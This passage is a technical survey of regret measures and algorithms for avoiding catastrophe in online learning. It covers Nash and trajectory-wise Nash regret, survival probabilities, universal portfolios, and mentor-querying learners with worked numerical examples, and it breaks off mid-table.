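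Other work extends Nash regret to linear bandits, in which each arm is a list of $d$ numbers and its mean payoff is a linear function of them, so the learner can estimate the payoffs of arms it has never pulled. Sawarni and colleagues' algorithm, LinNash, has Nash regret of order $d^{5/4}\log T/\sqrt{T}$ when there are infinitely many arms. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) reduces this to order $d\log T/\sqrt{T}$, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

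They tested two versions of their algorithm on problems built from web-search data, with $d = 10$ and up to 100 million rounds. Both reduced Nash regret faster than LinNash, which was unstable in runs of 10 million rounds. But ignoring constants, $d\log T/\sqrt{T}$ is about 0.018 for 100 million rounds. Measured against a perfectly safe arm, a regret of that size allows an expected total hazard of 1.8 million.

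### Taking the expectation after the geometric mean

Nash regret averages each round's payoff over all runs before multiplying, which is why shuffling the arms can hide a certain death. Ghosh reverses the order. Trajectory-wise Nash regret uses the geometric mean of each run and then averages over runs:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{NR}}_T = \mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt[T]{\mu_{I_1}\,\mu_{I_2}\cdots\mu_{I_T}}\,\right].$$

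Ghosh argues that a clinical trial happens only once, so its patients care about the sequence of treatments they get rather than an average over hypothetical trials.

Barman and colleagues had already defined this quantity in an appendix and shown that it is never smaller than Nash regret. They preferred the original because it measures each patient's prospects in advance. They also considered using the actual rewards in place of the arms' means, but rejected this as unreasonable because a single unlucky reward of 0 would reduce the score to 0, even for an algorithm that always pulled the best arm.

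Ghosh's Proposition 3.2 shows that if the best arm has a mean payoff of 1 and another has a mean payoff of 0, the trajectory-wise regret is at least the probability that the algorithm ever pulls the zero arm. This is because a single zero factor makes the whole product zero, and so also its $T$-th root. A learner can't find out whether an unknown arm is the best one without trying it, so no algorithm can bring this regret to zero on every problem. The same dilemma appears in "Heaven or Hell".

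Under the older definition, a zero payoff in every run can have almost no effect on the regret, because each round's payoff is averaged over runs. Suppose the learner pulls the zero arm exactly once in each run, in a round it picks at random, and otherwise pulls an arm that pays 1. Every round then has an expected payoff of $1 - 1/T$. The geometric mean of these expected payoffs is the same, so the Nash regret is only $1/T$. But no run survives, so the trajectory-wise regret is 1. If the zero pull instead comes in the same round of every run, both regrets are 1, so the older definition does not avoid the problem of zero arms altogether, as Ghosh suggests it does.

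To get a useful bound, Ghosh assumes that every arm's mean is at least some $\mu_{\min} > 0$, which the algorithm doesn't need to know. The algorithm, called RR-NCB, first pulls the arms in a fixed rotation and then follows NCB's rule with slightly different constants. Its trajectory-wise regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log T}{T}} + \frac{k\log T\,\log(1/\mu_{\min})}{T},$$

plus a smaller term. A similar bound holds for the geometric mean of a single run with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if $\log(kT/\delta)$ replaces $\log T$.

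Ghosh considers the effect of $\mu_{\min}$ minor because it appears only in terms that shrink at least as fast as $1/T$. That is right for a geometric mean, but each pull of the worst arm multiplies the survival product by $\mu_{\min}$. If $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.01, ten such pulls reduce the product by a factor of $10^{20}$.

The proof bounds $R$, the log regret per round against the best arm. In each run, the geometric mean equals $\mu^* e^{-R}$. Since $1 - e^{-R} \le R$, the geometric mean falls short of $\mu^*$ by at most $\mu^* R$, so it is enough to show that $R$ is small. Ghosh's argument allows the total log regret to grow like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, while Plaut and colleagues require the total to tend to zero.

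Ghosh ran simulations with 200 random seeds, up to 10,000 rounds and a best arm with a mean of 0.9. Trajectory-wise regret was higher than ordinary Nash regret, but the gap narrowed as the runs got longer. Raising the worst arm's mean from 0.12 to 0.40 made little difference. The simulations presumably used smaller constants than the theorem. With the theorem's constants, exploration ends only after some arm's total reward reaches about 34,800, which is impossible in 10,000 rounds. If each arm's mean were the probability of surviving a round, even always playing the best arm would give only about a $10^{-458}$ chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds.

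Changing the order of averaging leaves the $T$-th root in place, which can still reverse a ranking. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, one policy has a survival product of 1 in half of its runs and 0 in the others, while another always has a survival product of 0.001. Their survival probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001. But the $T$-th root of 0.001 is 0.9993, so the trajectory-wise regret against a perfectly safe arm is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.0007 for the second.

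This problem is closely related to the one with expected logarithms. The average of $S^a$ over runs is the survival probability when $a = 1$, and the average geometric mean in Ghosh's definition when $a = 1/T$. As $a$ approaches zero, ranking policies by this average approaches ranking them by expected logarithm. For long runs, trajectory-wise regret therefore ranks policies nearly the same as expected log regret does, but the differences between them appear about $T$ times smaller.

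### Converting regret into survival

If the comparison policy is perfectly safe and the Nash regret is at most $r$, the average expected hazard per round is at most $r$. The expected total hazard is then at most $rT$, so the learner survives with probability at least $1 - rT$. This bound reaches zero at $r = 1/T$ and can't be improved there, because the learner that pulls a fatal arm once at a uniformly random time has Nash regret $1/T$ and survives with probability zero.

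For trajectory-wise regret, let $G$ be the geometric mean of a run, so that $S = G^T$. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}[G^T] \ge (\mathbb{E}[G])^T \ge (1-r)^T.$$

This is always positive for $r < 1$, but it is tiny unless $r$ is of order $1/T$ or smaller. The last column of the table uses the best regret bounds described above. The bounds in the first two rows require a suitable mentor, and the log regret bound also requires payoffs bounded away from zero.

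| Regret, at most $r$ | Guaranteed survival | With $r = 0.001$, $T = 10{,}000$ | Regret needed for 0.99 survival, $T = 10{,}000$ | Guaranteed survival as $T$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | $1 - r$ | 0.999 | 0.01 | tends to 1 |
| Expected log | $e^{-r}$ | 0.999 | 0.01 | tends to 1 |
| Nash | $1 - rT$, if positive | none | 0.000001 | none |
| Trajectory-wise Nash | $(1-r)^T$ | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | tends to 0 |

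## What a learner can guarantee with little or no outside help

Even with no mentor and no feedback, a learner can guarantee a fixed share of the best policy's chance of survival. It picks one of its $N$ candidate policies at random before the first round and follows it to the end. If policy $i$ has survival product $S_i$, the learner survives with probability

$$\frac{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_N}{N} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\max_i S_i,$$

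because the sum includes the best policy's product and none of the other terms is negative. For example, a surgical robot might have four candidate policies with survival products of 0.99, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. It survives with probability 0.3975, and the guarantee is 0.2475.

The guarantee does not depend on the number of rounds. It also holds in an MDP, where actions affect later inputs, because the learner acts exactly as its chosen policy would have from the start.

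In the earlier bandit example, the safer arm also gave higher rewards, and an efficient algorithm survived a million rounds with probability 0.001. If a learner instead picks one of the two arms at random and always plays it, it survives at least half the time. But its additive regret is linear, because in half of its runs it plays the worse arm forever.

The logarithm of the learner's survival probability is at most $\ln N$ below that of the best policy, or about 1.4 below for four policies. This gap is a form of log regret that averages over runs before taking the logarithm. The expected log regret defined earlier would be infinite here, because the robot sometimes picks the policy that never survives.

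The probabilities don't have to be equal. If the learner picks policy $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, it survives with probability at least $\pi_i S_i$. A designer who trusts one policy can give it a probability of 0.9 and keep at least 90% of its survival probability.

### The same rule in prediction and investment

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) studies forecasters that give a probability for every possible outcome, such as a 40% chance of rain. A forecaster's log loss in a round is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Its total loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, and the probability of survival is also a product over rounds.

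The mixture forecaster averages the forecasts of $N$ experts, weighting each expert by the product of the probabilities that expert gave to the outcomes so far. Its total log loss is at most $\ln N$ more than the best expert's.

The learner that keeps one random policy follows the same formula. Let $S_{i,t}$ be the survival product of policy $i$ over the first $t$ rounds, with $S_{i,0} = 1$. Among the runs that survive the first $t-1$ rounds, the share that follow policy $i$ is proportional to $S_{i,t-1}$. The chance of surviving round $t$, given survival so far, is therefore

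$$\frac{S_{1,t} + \dots + S_{N,t}}{S_{1,t-1} + \dots + S_{N,t-1}}.$$

When we multiply these fractions over all rounds, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the average of the $N$ survival products.

Runs with dangerous policies tend to end early, so the learner doesn't have to calculate weights from observed outcomes as the forecaster does. If the learner is equally likely to start with a perfectly safe policy or one with a hazard of 0.1 per round, about 74% of the runs that survive ten rounds follow the safe one.

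Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a similar approach for an investor, who splits an initial sum equally among $N$ strategies and never moves money between them. The final wealth is the average of what the strategies would each have produced from the whole sum, so it is at least $1/N$ of what the best one would have produced. The investor is certain to get this average, but a surgeon can't split a patient among four policies, so the average is only the patient's probability of survival.

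*Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996) extends the idea to infinitely many strategies. A constantly rebalanced portfolio keeps a fixed proportion of wealth in each stock by trading every day. Suppose one stock never changes in price and another alternately halves and doubles. Holding either stock gains nothing in the long run. But an investor who returns to an even split every day multiplies their wealth by 3/4 on one day and 3/2 on the next, a gain of 12.5% every two days.

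Cover's universal portfolio in effect splits the money equally among managers, one for each possible proportion, and pools the results at the end. With two stocks, its wealth after $T$ days is typically smaller than the best rebalanced portfolio's by a factor of order $\sqrt{T}$. Each additional stock multiplies that factor by another $\sqrt{T}$.

*Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, by Cover and Ordentlich, proves a bound for a weighted version that holds for every sequence of prices. With two stocks and no side information, the log regret is at most $\frac12\ln(T+1) + \ln 2$. After 10,000 days, the investor has at least 1/200 of the best portfolio's wealth. In the example with the halving and doubling stock, the best portfolio grows by a factor of 200 in about 90 days, so the investor is at most about 90 days behind.

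This is an excellent result for an investor, but a product of survival probabilities never grows, so a learner can't make up for losing a factor of 200. Even if the best policy is perfectly safe, the same log regret guarantees the learner only a 0.005 probability of surviving 10,000 rounds.

Suppose a learner applies Cover's method to two actions, one always safe and the other always fatal. It draws a number $b$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and in every round it takes the safe action with probability $b$. It survives with probability

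$$\int_0^1 b^T\,db = \frac{1}{T+1},$$

or about 0.0001 over 10,000 rounds. If it had considered only the two policies that always take the same action, it would have survived with probability 1/2.

### Why no learner can guarantee more

Suppose a learner has $N$ actions and has tried none of them. One is always safe and the others are immediately fatal. The learner's first-round probabilities for the actions add up to 1, so it picks at least one action with probability at most $1/N$. If that action is the safe one, the learner survives with probability at most $1/N$, while the best policy guarantees survival.

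With ten actions, the worst-case multiplicative regret is at least 0.9, no matter how long the run is. Feedback doesn't help because it comes only after the first choice, so no learner can make the regret tend to zero without more information. Picking one action at random and keeping it achieves the best possible guarantee.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that the $\ln N$ bound for forecasters can't be improved in general either. For instance, if eight experts are each certain of a different sequence of three yes-or-no outcomes, they cover all eight possible sequences, so one expert will be right. The forecaster's probabilities for the eight sequences add up to 1, so at least one is 1/8 or less.

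"Heaven or Hell" is the same problem with two actions, except that the learner ends up in a bad state instead of dying. Suppose the learner takes action 1 with probability $p$. Compared with a mentor who goes to Heaven, its expected regret is $(1-p)(T-1)$ if action 1 leads to Heaven and $p(T-1)$ if action 1 leads to Hell. For any $p$, at least one of these is at least $(T-1)/2$, so the learner cannot guarantee sublinear regret.

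In their MDP paper, Plaut and colleagues group the assumptions researchers use to avoid this problem into three kinds: every error is recoverable, the learner has prior knowledge about safety, or the learner can get outside help. The prior knowledge may be a complete list of catastrophic actions or a single policy known to be safe.

A learner that knows a safe action can survive by always taking it, but its reward may be very low. In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining always gives a reward of 0, and the learner also knows one input for which acting is beneficial. Rewards change by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that input. Their algorithm acts only within a certain distance of the known input and stops acting wherever its results indicate harm. The permitted distance grows with the horizon. The algorithm's additive regret is sublinear for inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution.

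They also prove that this caution can't always work. Suppose every input is at distance $T$ from the known one, with $T = 1{,}000$ and $L = 1$. Acting might earn 1 in every round or lose 999 in every round. A learner that never acts could miss out on 1,000 in total, and one that acts even once could lose 999. The learner's worst-case expected regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ whatever it does.

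### A mentor who answers only a few queries

One query to a mentor who knows the way to Heaven would solve "Heaven or Hell". A learner that keeps meeting new situations needs more help. Plaut and colleagues prove in their ICML paper that if the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's worst-case multiplicative regret tends to 1. For any such learner and a long enough run, there is a problem where the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one.

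The theorem holds even under local generalization, an assumption that helps the learner. Under this assumption, if the learner copies the mentor's action from a different input, the survival probability changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. Advice about one situation is therefore nearly as good in a very similar one.

Plaut and colleagues construct the hard problem as follows:

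1. Every input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions.
2. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into $f$ sections of equal width. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe.
3. The other action has no hazard at the edges of the section. Towards the middle its hazard rises with slope $L$, up to a maximum of $L/(2f)$.
4. The mentor knows the result of every coin toss and always takes the safe action.

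Both actions are safe at the edges of each section, so the safe action can change between sections without a jump in hazard. The coin tosses are independent, so a query reveals the safe action in one section and nothing about the others.

In a section where it has never made a query, the learner can only guess. The wrong action has an average hazard of $L/(4f)$ across the section, and the learner guesses wrong half the time on average, so a guess has an average hazard of $L/(8f)$. If the learner makes $Q$ queries, each in a different section, its total hazard is about

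$$H \approx \left(1 - \frac{Q}{f}\right)\frac{LT}{8f}.$$

This total becomes large only if $f$ is much larger than $Q$, so that most sections stay unqueried, and much smaller than $T$, so that the small hazards add up. Plaut and colleagues set $f$ to about $\sqrt{QT}$, which satisfies both conditions whenever $Q$ grows more slowly than $T$.

Suppose the run has 1,000,000 rounds, the learner makes 1,000 queries and $L = 1$. The problem then has about 31,600 sections, and the learner has to guess in about 30,600 of them. The wrong action has a hazard of at most 16 in a million, and a guess has an average hazard of about 4 in a million. But these hazards add up to about 3.8 over the run, so the learner survives with a probability of only about 0.02. Its additive regret is also about 3.8, or less than 0.000004 per round, which would count as a great success by the usual standard.

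This survival probability is an average over the coin tosses. For at least one arrangement of safe actions, the learner's survival probability must be no higher than that average, so the result also applies to a fixed problem without coin tosses.

The published proof uses looser constants than this calculation, so it only shows that the learner's survival probability is below about 0.9 here. The difference doesn't matter in the limit. If the learner makes $\sqrt{T}$ queries, it survives with probability about 0.3 over 10,000 rounds, 0.02 over a million and 0.000004 over a hundred million. The average hazard of a guess falls as the run gets longer, but not fast enough to offset the larger number of rounds.

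### Choosing the number of sections

For a million rounds and 1,000 queries, the learner's survival depends on the number of sections like this:

| Sections | Sections without a query | Largest hazard of a wrong action | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.00025 | below $10^{-12}$ |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| 31,600 | 30,600 | 0.000016 | 0.02 |
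| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.000005 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.88 |

With 1,000 sections, the learner can avoid all mistakes by querying the mentor the first time it meets each one. With a million sections, one for each round, it can query hardly any of them, but its mistakes are too small to matter much. Even if it were wrong every time, it would survive with probability at least about $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61, as calculated earlier. This is why Plaut and colleagues can't use $T$ sections.

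In this example, the learner would do worst with about 2,000 sections, twice the number of queries. But using two sections per query wouldn't prove the theorem for a learner that makes only one query in the whole run, because it would have to guess in just one section and would survive at least half the time. With $\sqrt{QT}$ sections, the number of guesses grows with the horizon even if the number of queries doesn't.

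### Which assumptions could change the result

Knowing $L$ or seeing all the inputs in advance doesn't help the learner, since only the coin tosses are hidden. Limiting the average number of queries instead of the number in each run doesn't help either. If a learner makes 1,000 queries on average in a run of a million rounds, it makes more than 31,600 in at most about 3% of runs, so a cap at that number would rarely affect it.

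Querying the mentor in a fixed share of rounds does help. With 100,000 queries in a million rounds, the learner could survive this kind of problem with probability about 0.76, even with the worst number of sections. However, it would never become self-sufficient.

The construction also relies on the learner not observing its payoffs. If it could see the exact survival probability after each action, one guess would reveal the safe action for a whole section. One guess in each of the $f$ sections has a total hazard of about $L/8$, so with $L = 1$ the learner would survive with probability about 0.88 without any queries. A real learner can't see this probability, but it can learn more from some experiences than from a safe round. In their MDP paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food safety after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. Their model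 doesn't include this kind of learning, which they suggest as a possible way to learn cautiously without a mentor.

Another assumption is that the mentor's policy could be almost anything. With $f$ sections there are $2^f$ possible policies, and $f$ grows with the horizon. If the learner knew that the safe action changed only once between 0 and 1, it would also learn about many other sections from a query in one.

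But a small set of possible policies isn't enough without local generalization. To show this, Plaut and colleagues consider a mentor who takes action 1 inside a single interval and action 0 everywhere else, so two numbers describe the whole policy. Any departure from the mentor's action is immediately fatal. They again divide the range into sections and hide the interval in one of them.

With 1,000 queries across 31,600 sections, the learner has about a 3% chance of finding the hidden section. About 32 of the million inputs fall in that section. If the learner keeps taking action 0, the first of these inputs is fatal. If it tries action 1 in a section it hasn't queried, it almost certainly picks the wrong section and dies. Its chance of survival is therefore about 3%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

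## Asking a mentor so that total risk falls towards zero

If the mentor's policy could be anything, a learner that makes few queries is almost sure to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where the policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. They prove that, as the horizon grows, the algorithm's multiplicative regret and the share of rounds in which it queries the mentor both tend to zero.

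### Mistakes times cost

Call a round a mistake if the learner's action differs from the one the mentor would take. In every other round the two payoffs are equal, so the learner can fall short of the mentor only in its mistakes. By the earlier lemma on products, the total of these shortfalls is an upper limit on the multiplicative regret. Hence

$$\text{multiplicative regret} \;\le\; \text{number of mistakes} \times \text{largest cost of a mistake},$$

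where the cost is the amount by which the mistake lowers that round's survival probability.

Keeping total risk low requires limiting both the number of mistakes and the hazard of each one. A learner that makes only nine mistakes may still die at the first, and a learner whose mistakes each add at most 0.0001 to the total hazard can reach a total of 100 by making a million of them.

Under the local generalization assumption, copying the mentor's action from an input at distance $r$ lowers the survival probability by at most $Lr$ compared with asking. Inputs are now lists of $n$ numbers, with straight-line distance between them. Plaut and colleagues' later work on MDPs gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that only records size, and a better encoding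 would place the two spots far apart. Local generalization also follows, with constant $2L$, from the more familiar assumption that each action's survival probability changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, provided the mentor always picks the safest action.

A learner that relies on distance alone, copying the nearest advice and querying whenever there is none within $r$, needs too many queries to keep its total loss small. In the worst case it loses $Lr$ in every round, or $LrT$ in total. Making that total small requires $r$ to be far below $1/T$, and covering even a one-dimensional range at that spacing takes more queries than there are rounds.

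The learner therefore also has to predict the mentor's action, which is possible if the set of candidate policies is simple. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force. Another is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies can produce every combination of two actions. For example, policies that switch action at a single threshold have VC dimension 1. A finite VC dimension is a weaker requirement than a finite Littlestone dimension, so Plaut and colleagues also assume that the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no region is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

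### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm handles two actions. It starts with the horizon $T$, the set of candidate policies, the set's dimension $d$ and a precision $\varepsilon$.

1. It replaces the candidates with a finite list, called a cover. For a set with finite VC dimension, the list has at most $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ policies, and every candidate agrees with one of them on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the input space. For a set with finite Littlestone dimension, the list has at most $(eT/d)^d$ policies, and one of them agrees with the mentor in all $T$ rounds.
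2. It gives each policy on the list a weight of 1. It sets the query probability to $p = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$ and picks a small learning rate $\eta$.
3. In each round, it queries the mentor with probability $p$. After such a query it multiplies the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by $e^{-\eta/p}$, unless they all disagreed. For this round it follows a policy with the smallest loss, which agrees with the mentor if any policy does.
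4. If it makes no random query, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights, as Hedge does.
5. It looks up the stored inputs on which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy now proposes. If the nearest one is more than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ away, or if there are none, it queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the input with the answer.
6. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

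(The pseudocode omits the division by $p$ in step 3, but the proof needs it.)

In step 5, an example counts only if the action is the same. If the robot proposes a cut, it needs a similar case in which the surgeon cut. A similar case in which the surgeon stopped doesn't help, because local generalization then implies only that stopping is nearly as safe as whatever the surgeon would do now.

The random queries in step 3 limit the number of mistakes. Distance queries alone would give a skewed sample, because they occur only on unfamiliar inputs. A random query is equally likely in every round, so random queries soon expose a policy that is often wrong. Matteo Russo and co-authors had already analysed this version of Hedge. If the list has $N$ policies and one of them always matches the mentor, the expected number of mistakes is at most $2\ln N/p^2$.

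Suppose the robot's input is a single sensor reading between 0 and 1, with $L = 1$, and the surgeon's policy is one of 1,000 candidates. Over a million rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the robot makes a random query in a tenth of the rounds and treats a reading as unfamiliar if the nearest relevant example is more than 0.0001 away. It makes at most 1,382 mistakes on average, and each adds at most 0.0001 to its multiplicative regret, so the total is at most 0.14.

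To show that the distance rule doesn't trigger a query in nearly every round, Plaut and colleagues split its queries according to whether the proposed action was right. The bound on mistakes implies that the action was wrong in at most 1,382 of them on average. When the action was right, the new reading must be more than 0.0001 away from every earlier reading in this group with the same action, since otherwise the robot would have had a close enough example. At most 10,000 such readings fit between 0 and 1, or 20,000 for both actions together. With the 100,000 random queries, the upper limit is about 121,000 queries in total.

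The split is necessary because the full set of queried inputs may include some that are close together. The robot can query the mentor on two nearly identical readings if it proposed the wrong action for one of them.

### The guarantee and the number of dimensions

A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes mistakes both rarer and cheaper, but it takes more queries. Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$. By their Theorem 5.2, the expected multiplicative regret is then at most of order

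$$\frac{dL\log T}{\sigma\,T^{1/(2n+1)}},$$

and the expected number of queries is at most of order

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\left(D^n + \frac{d\log T}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two inputs. With a finite Littlestone dimension, the inputs can be fully adversarial and $\sigma$ drops out. (For smooth inputs, the steps of the proof give $(\log T)^{3/2}$ in the regret bound instead of $\log T$, which leaves the exponent unchanged.)

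Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows like $T^{1/(2n+1)}$ while the cost of each falls like $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. In one dimension, a run a thousand times longer has ten times as many mistakes, but each costs a hundredth as much. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions rises, as these values for a million rounds show:

| Dimensions | Mistakes | Cost of each | Regret | Queries |
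|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

In ten dimensions, the learner queries the mentor in 72% of rounds and still has a regret bound of 0.52. Restoring the factor $\log T$, which is about 14, raises the bound above 1 and makes it meaningless. Reducing $T^{-1/21}$ to 0.01 would take $10^{42}$ rounds.

No other choice of $\varepsilon$ would help much. The regret bound tends to zero only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $T^{-n/(n+1)}$, and the query bound is sublinear only if $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $1/T$. For a million rounds, that leaves a range of 0.000001 to 0.001 in one dimension, but only 0.000001 to 0.0000035 in ten.

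### The same bound for the sum

Theorem 5.3 gives additive regret the same bound as multiplicative regret, of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$ with a factor of $dL/\sigma$. The algorithm does not involve a product. The proof compares payoffs round by round and bounds the sum of the learner's shortfalls, which neither kind of regret can exceed.

Therefore, if a learner achieves subconstant regret for the sum by limiting its shortfalls, without using gains in some rounds to offset losses in others, it also achieves subconstant regret for the product.

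The algorithm also never observes a payoff, so payoffs can affect its actions only through the inputs an adversary chooses. Plaut and colleagues point out that, for a given way of generating inputs and mentor actions, the bounds hold simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization, so the surgeon doesn't have to say which harms count or how likely each one is.

### A simpler algorithm for one dimension

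For inputs on a line, Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm with explicit constants. It assumes the mentor's policy divides the line into at most $K$ segments, with one action in each. The learner doesn't need to know $K$ or $L$.

It divides the line into buckets of length $1/g$, where $g$ is a number chosen in advance. The first time an input falls in a bucket, the learner queries the mentor, and it copies the answer for later inputs in that bucket. After a bucket has served $T/g$ rounds, the learner splits it into two halves and queries again in a half that has no answer yet. Theorem D.2 states that

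$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2LKT}{g^2}, \qquad \text{queries} \le (D+4)\,g,$$

for both additive and multiplicative regret, even if an adversary picks the inputs.

Suppose the surgeon cuts if a reading between 0 and 1 is below some threshold and stops otherwise, so there are two segments. With $L = 1$, a million rounds and $g = 10{,}000$, the regret is at most 0.04 and the learner makes at most 50,000 queries.

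The learner can go wrong only in the bucket that contains the threshold. This bucket is 0.0001 long, so each mistake in it costs at most 0.0001, and it serves at most 100 rounds before it splits. Its successor is half as long and also serves at most 100 rounds, and so on. The total cost is at most

$$100 \times (0.0001 + 0.00005 + 0.000025 + \dots) = 0.02.$$

The theorem gives 0.04 because it counts segments instead of the boundaries between them. The limit on queries is loose too, since the learner creates only about 30,000 buckets and makes at most one query in each.

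Without the splitting, an adversary could place all one million inputs near the threshold, in a bucket where each mistake can add as much as 0.0001 to the total. The total might then approach 100.

Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no learner can bound its mistakes against an adversary, and this one may err in almost every round. Its regret stays small because the loss from each mistake shrinks quickly. Some sets of policies are therefore learnable in this setting but not in standard online learning with adversarial inputs. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every set with finite VC dimension is learnable in this setting.

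### Making a standard learner safe

The original proof covers one version of Hedge. In the follow-up, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Plaut and colleagues give a two-part method for turning any suitable standard learner into one that avoids catastrophe.

Many standard learners expect to find out the correct action after every round. To save queries, the new learner asks the mentor at random in an expected $k$ of the $T$ rounds and passes only those rounds on to the standard learner. If the standard learner makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ rounds, the combination makes at most $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ mistakes in expectation. (The standard learner has to choose its action before it gets the answer, and $R$ must not curve upwards.)

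The second part is the distance check. The new learner works out which action the standard learner would take, and takes it if the mentor has taken that action on a similar enough input. Otherwise it queries the mentor. If inputs count as similar when they are within distance $r$, the new learner's additive regret is at most $Lr$ times the expected number of mistakes. The same round-by-round comparison also bounds its multiplicative regret.

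With 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is always right, the majority-vote learner described earlier makes at most nine mistakes. Suppose the robot uses it for a million rounds and queries at random in a tenth of them. The random choice to query is independent of whether the robot will make a mistake, so on average a tenth of its mistakes fall in queried rounds. At most nine mistakes can fall in those rounds, so the expected total number of mistakes is at most 90. With a distance limit of 0.0001, the regret is at most 0.009, and the robot makes about 120,000 queries on average.

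The older algorithm's bound for the same problem was 1,382 mistakes and a regret of 0.14, with about as many queries. Much of the difference comes from its learning rate, which leaves a policy with 93% of its weight after it disagrees with the surgeon. The majority-vote learner drops such a policy immediately, which is safe because the surgeon's own policy never disagrees with the surgeon.

For general policy sets, Plaut and colleagues choose $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and a distance limit of $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the old and new bounds compare as follows:

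| | ICML paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ |
| Queries | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| One dimension, a million rounds | 0.01 with 100,000 queries | 0.03 with 32,000 queries |
| Ten dimensions, a million rounds | 0.52 with 720,000 queries | 0.53 with 534,000 queries |

The regret is slightly higher, but the learner needs far fewer queries. If it made 100,000 queries in the one-dimensional case, as the older algorithm does, the new regret bound would be about 0.0001, a hundredth of the old bound.

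Both papers extend the method to more than two actions by running one copy of the learner for each action. Each copy predicts whether the mentor would take that action, so if every copy is right, their predictions together identify the mentor's action. The bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### When the learner doesn't know the horizon

All of these algorithms use $T$ to choose their settings. A learner that doesn't know $T$ must act the same way in its first 100 rounds whether the run lasts 100 rounds or a billion. Against a mentor who always picks the safest action, additive regret and log regret can't fall from one round to the next, so if the learner's expected regret is 0.001 after 100 rounds, it is at least 0.001 after a billion. Without knowing $T$, the learner can therefore have expected regret that tends to zero only if that regret is zero after every round.

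The same applies to multiplicative regret if the mentor is perfectly safe. If the mentor takes risks, the gap between the two products can shrink merely because the mentor's own survival probability is falling. With payoffs in each round of 0.5 for the mentor and 0.4 for the learner, the gap is 0.1 after one round and about 0.0009 after ten.

Regret can sometimes be exactly zero. Suppose the surgeon's policy is a threshold and the readings are uniformly random. A robot that queries the surgeon whenever past answers don't determine which side of the threshold a new reading is on never makes a mistake, and it needs only about 27 queries on average in a million rounds.

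But this depends heavily on the set of policies. The surgeon might stop when the reading falls within some unknown interval and cut otherwise. If every answer so far has been to cut, the interval might still contain the next reading, so a robot that accepts no risk has to query in every round.

Plaut and colleagues remark that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know $T$, including for their catastrophe-avoiding learner. A learner using such a trick plans for a short horizon, and each time it reaches the end, it starts again with a plan for twice as many rounds. This works well for an ordinary learner with sublinear regret, because the longest period dominates the total. For the catastrophe-avoiding learner, however, the shortest period dominates.

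For the bucket algorithm with two segments, $L = 1$ and $g = T^{2/3}$, the regret bound is $4T^{-1/3}$. If the first period lasts a million rounds and each later period is twice as long as the one before, the bounds for successive periods are 0.04, 0.032, 0.025 and so on. These add up to 0.19, so the total stays bounded but doesn't tend to zero. With a first period of one round, the sum is 19, which guarantees nothing. Doubling therefore removes the need to know $T$ only if a small constant regret is good enough.

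A learner can choose that constant in advance by dividing a fixed risk budget among the periods. Suppose the robot may have a total regret of 0.01 over an unlimited run. It can allow period $k$ a regret of

$$\frac{0.01}{k(k+1)}.$$

These amounts add up to 0.01, because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac1k - \frac{1}{k+1}$ and all but the first term cancel. In each period the robot restarts the bucket algorithm with $g$ just large enough to stay within that period's allowance. If the first period lasts a million rounds and each later one is twice as long as the one before, Theorem D.2 gives these limits:

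| Period | Rounds | Risk allowed | Queries, at most | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.005 | 141,000 | 14% |
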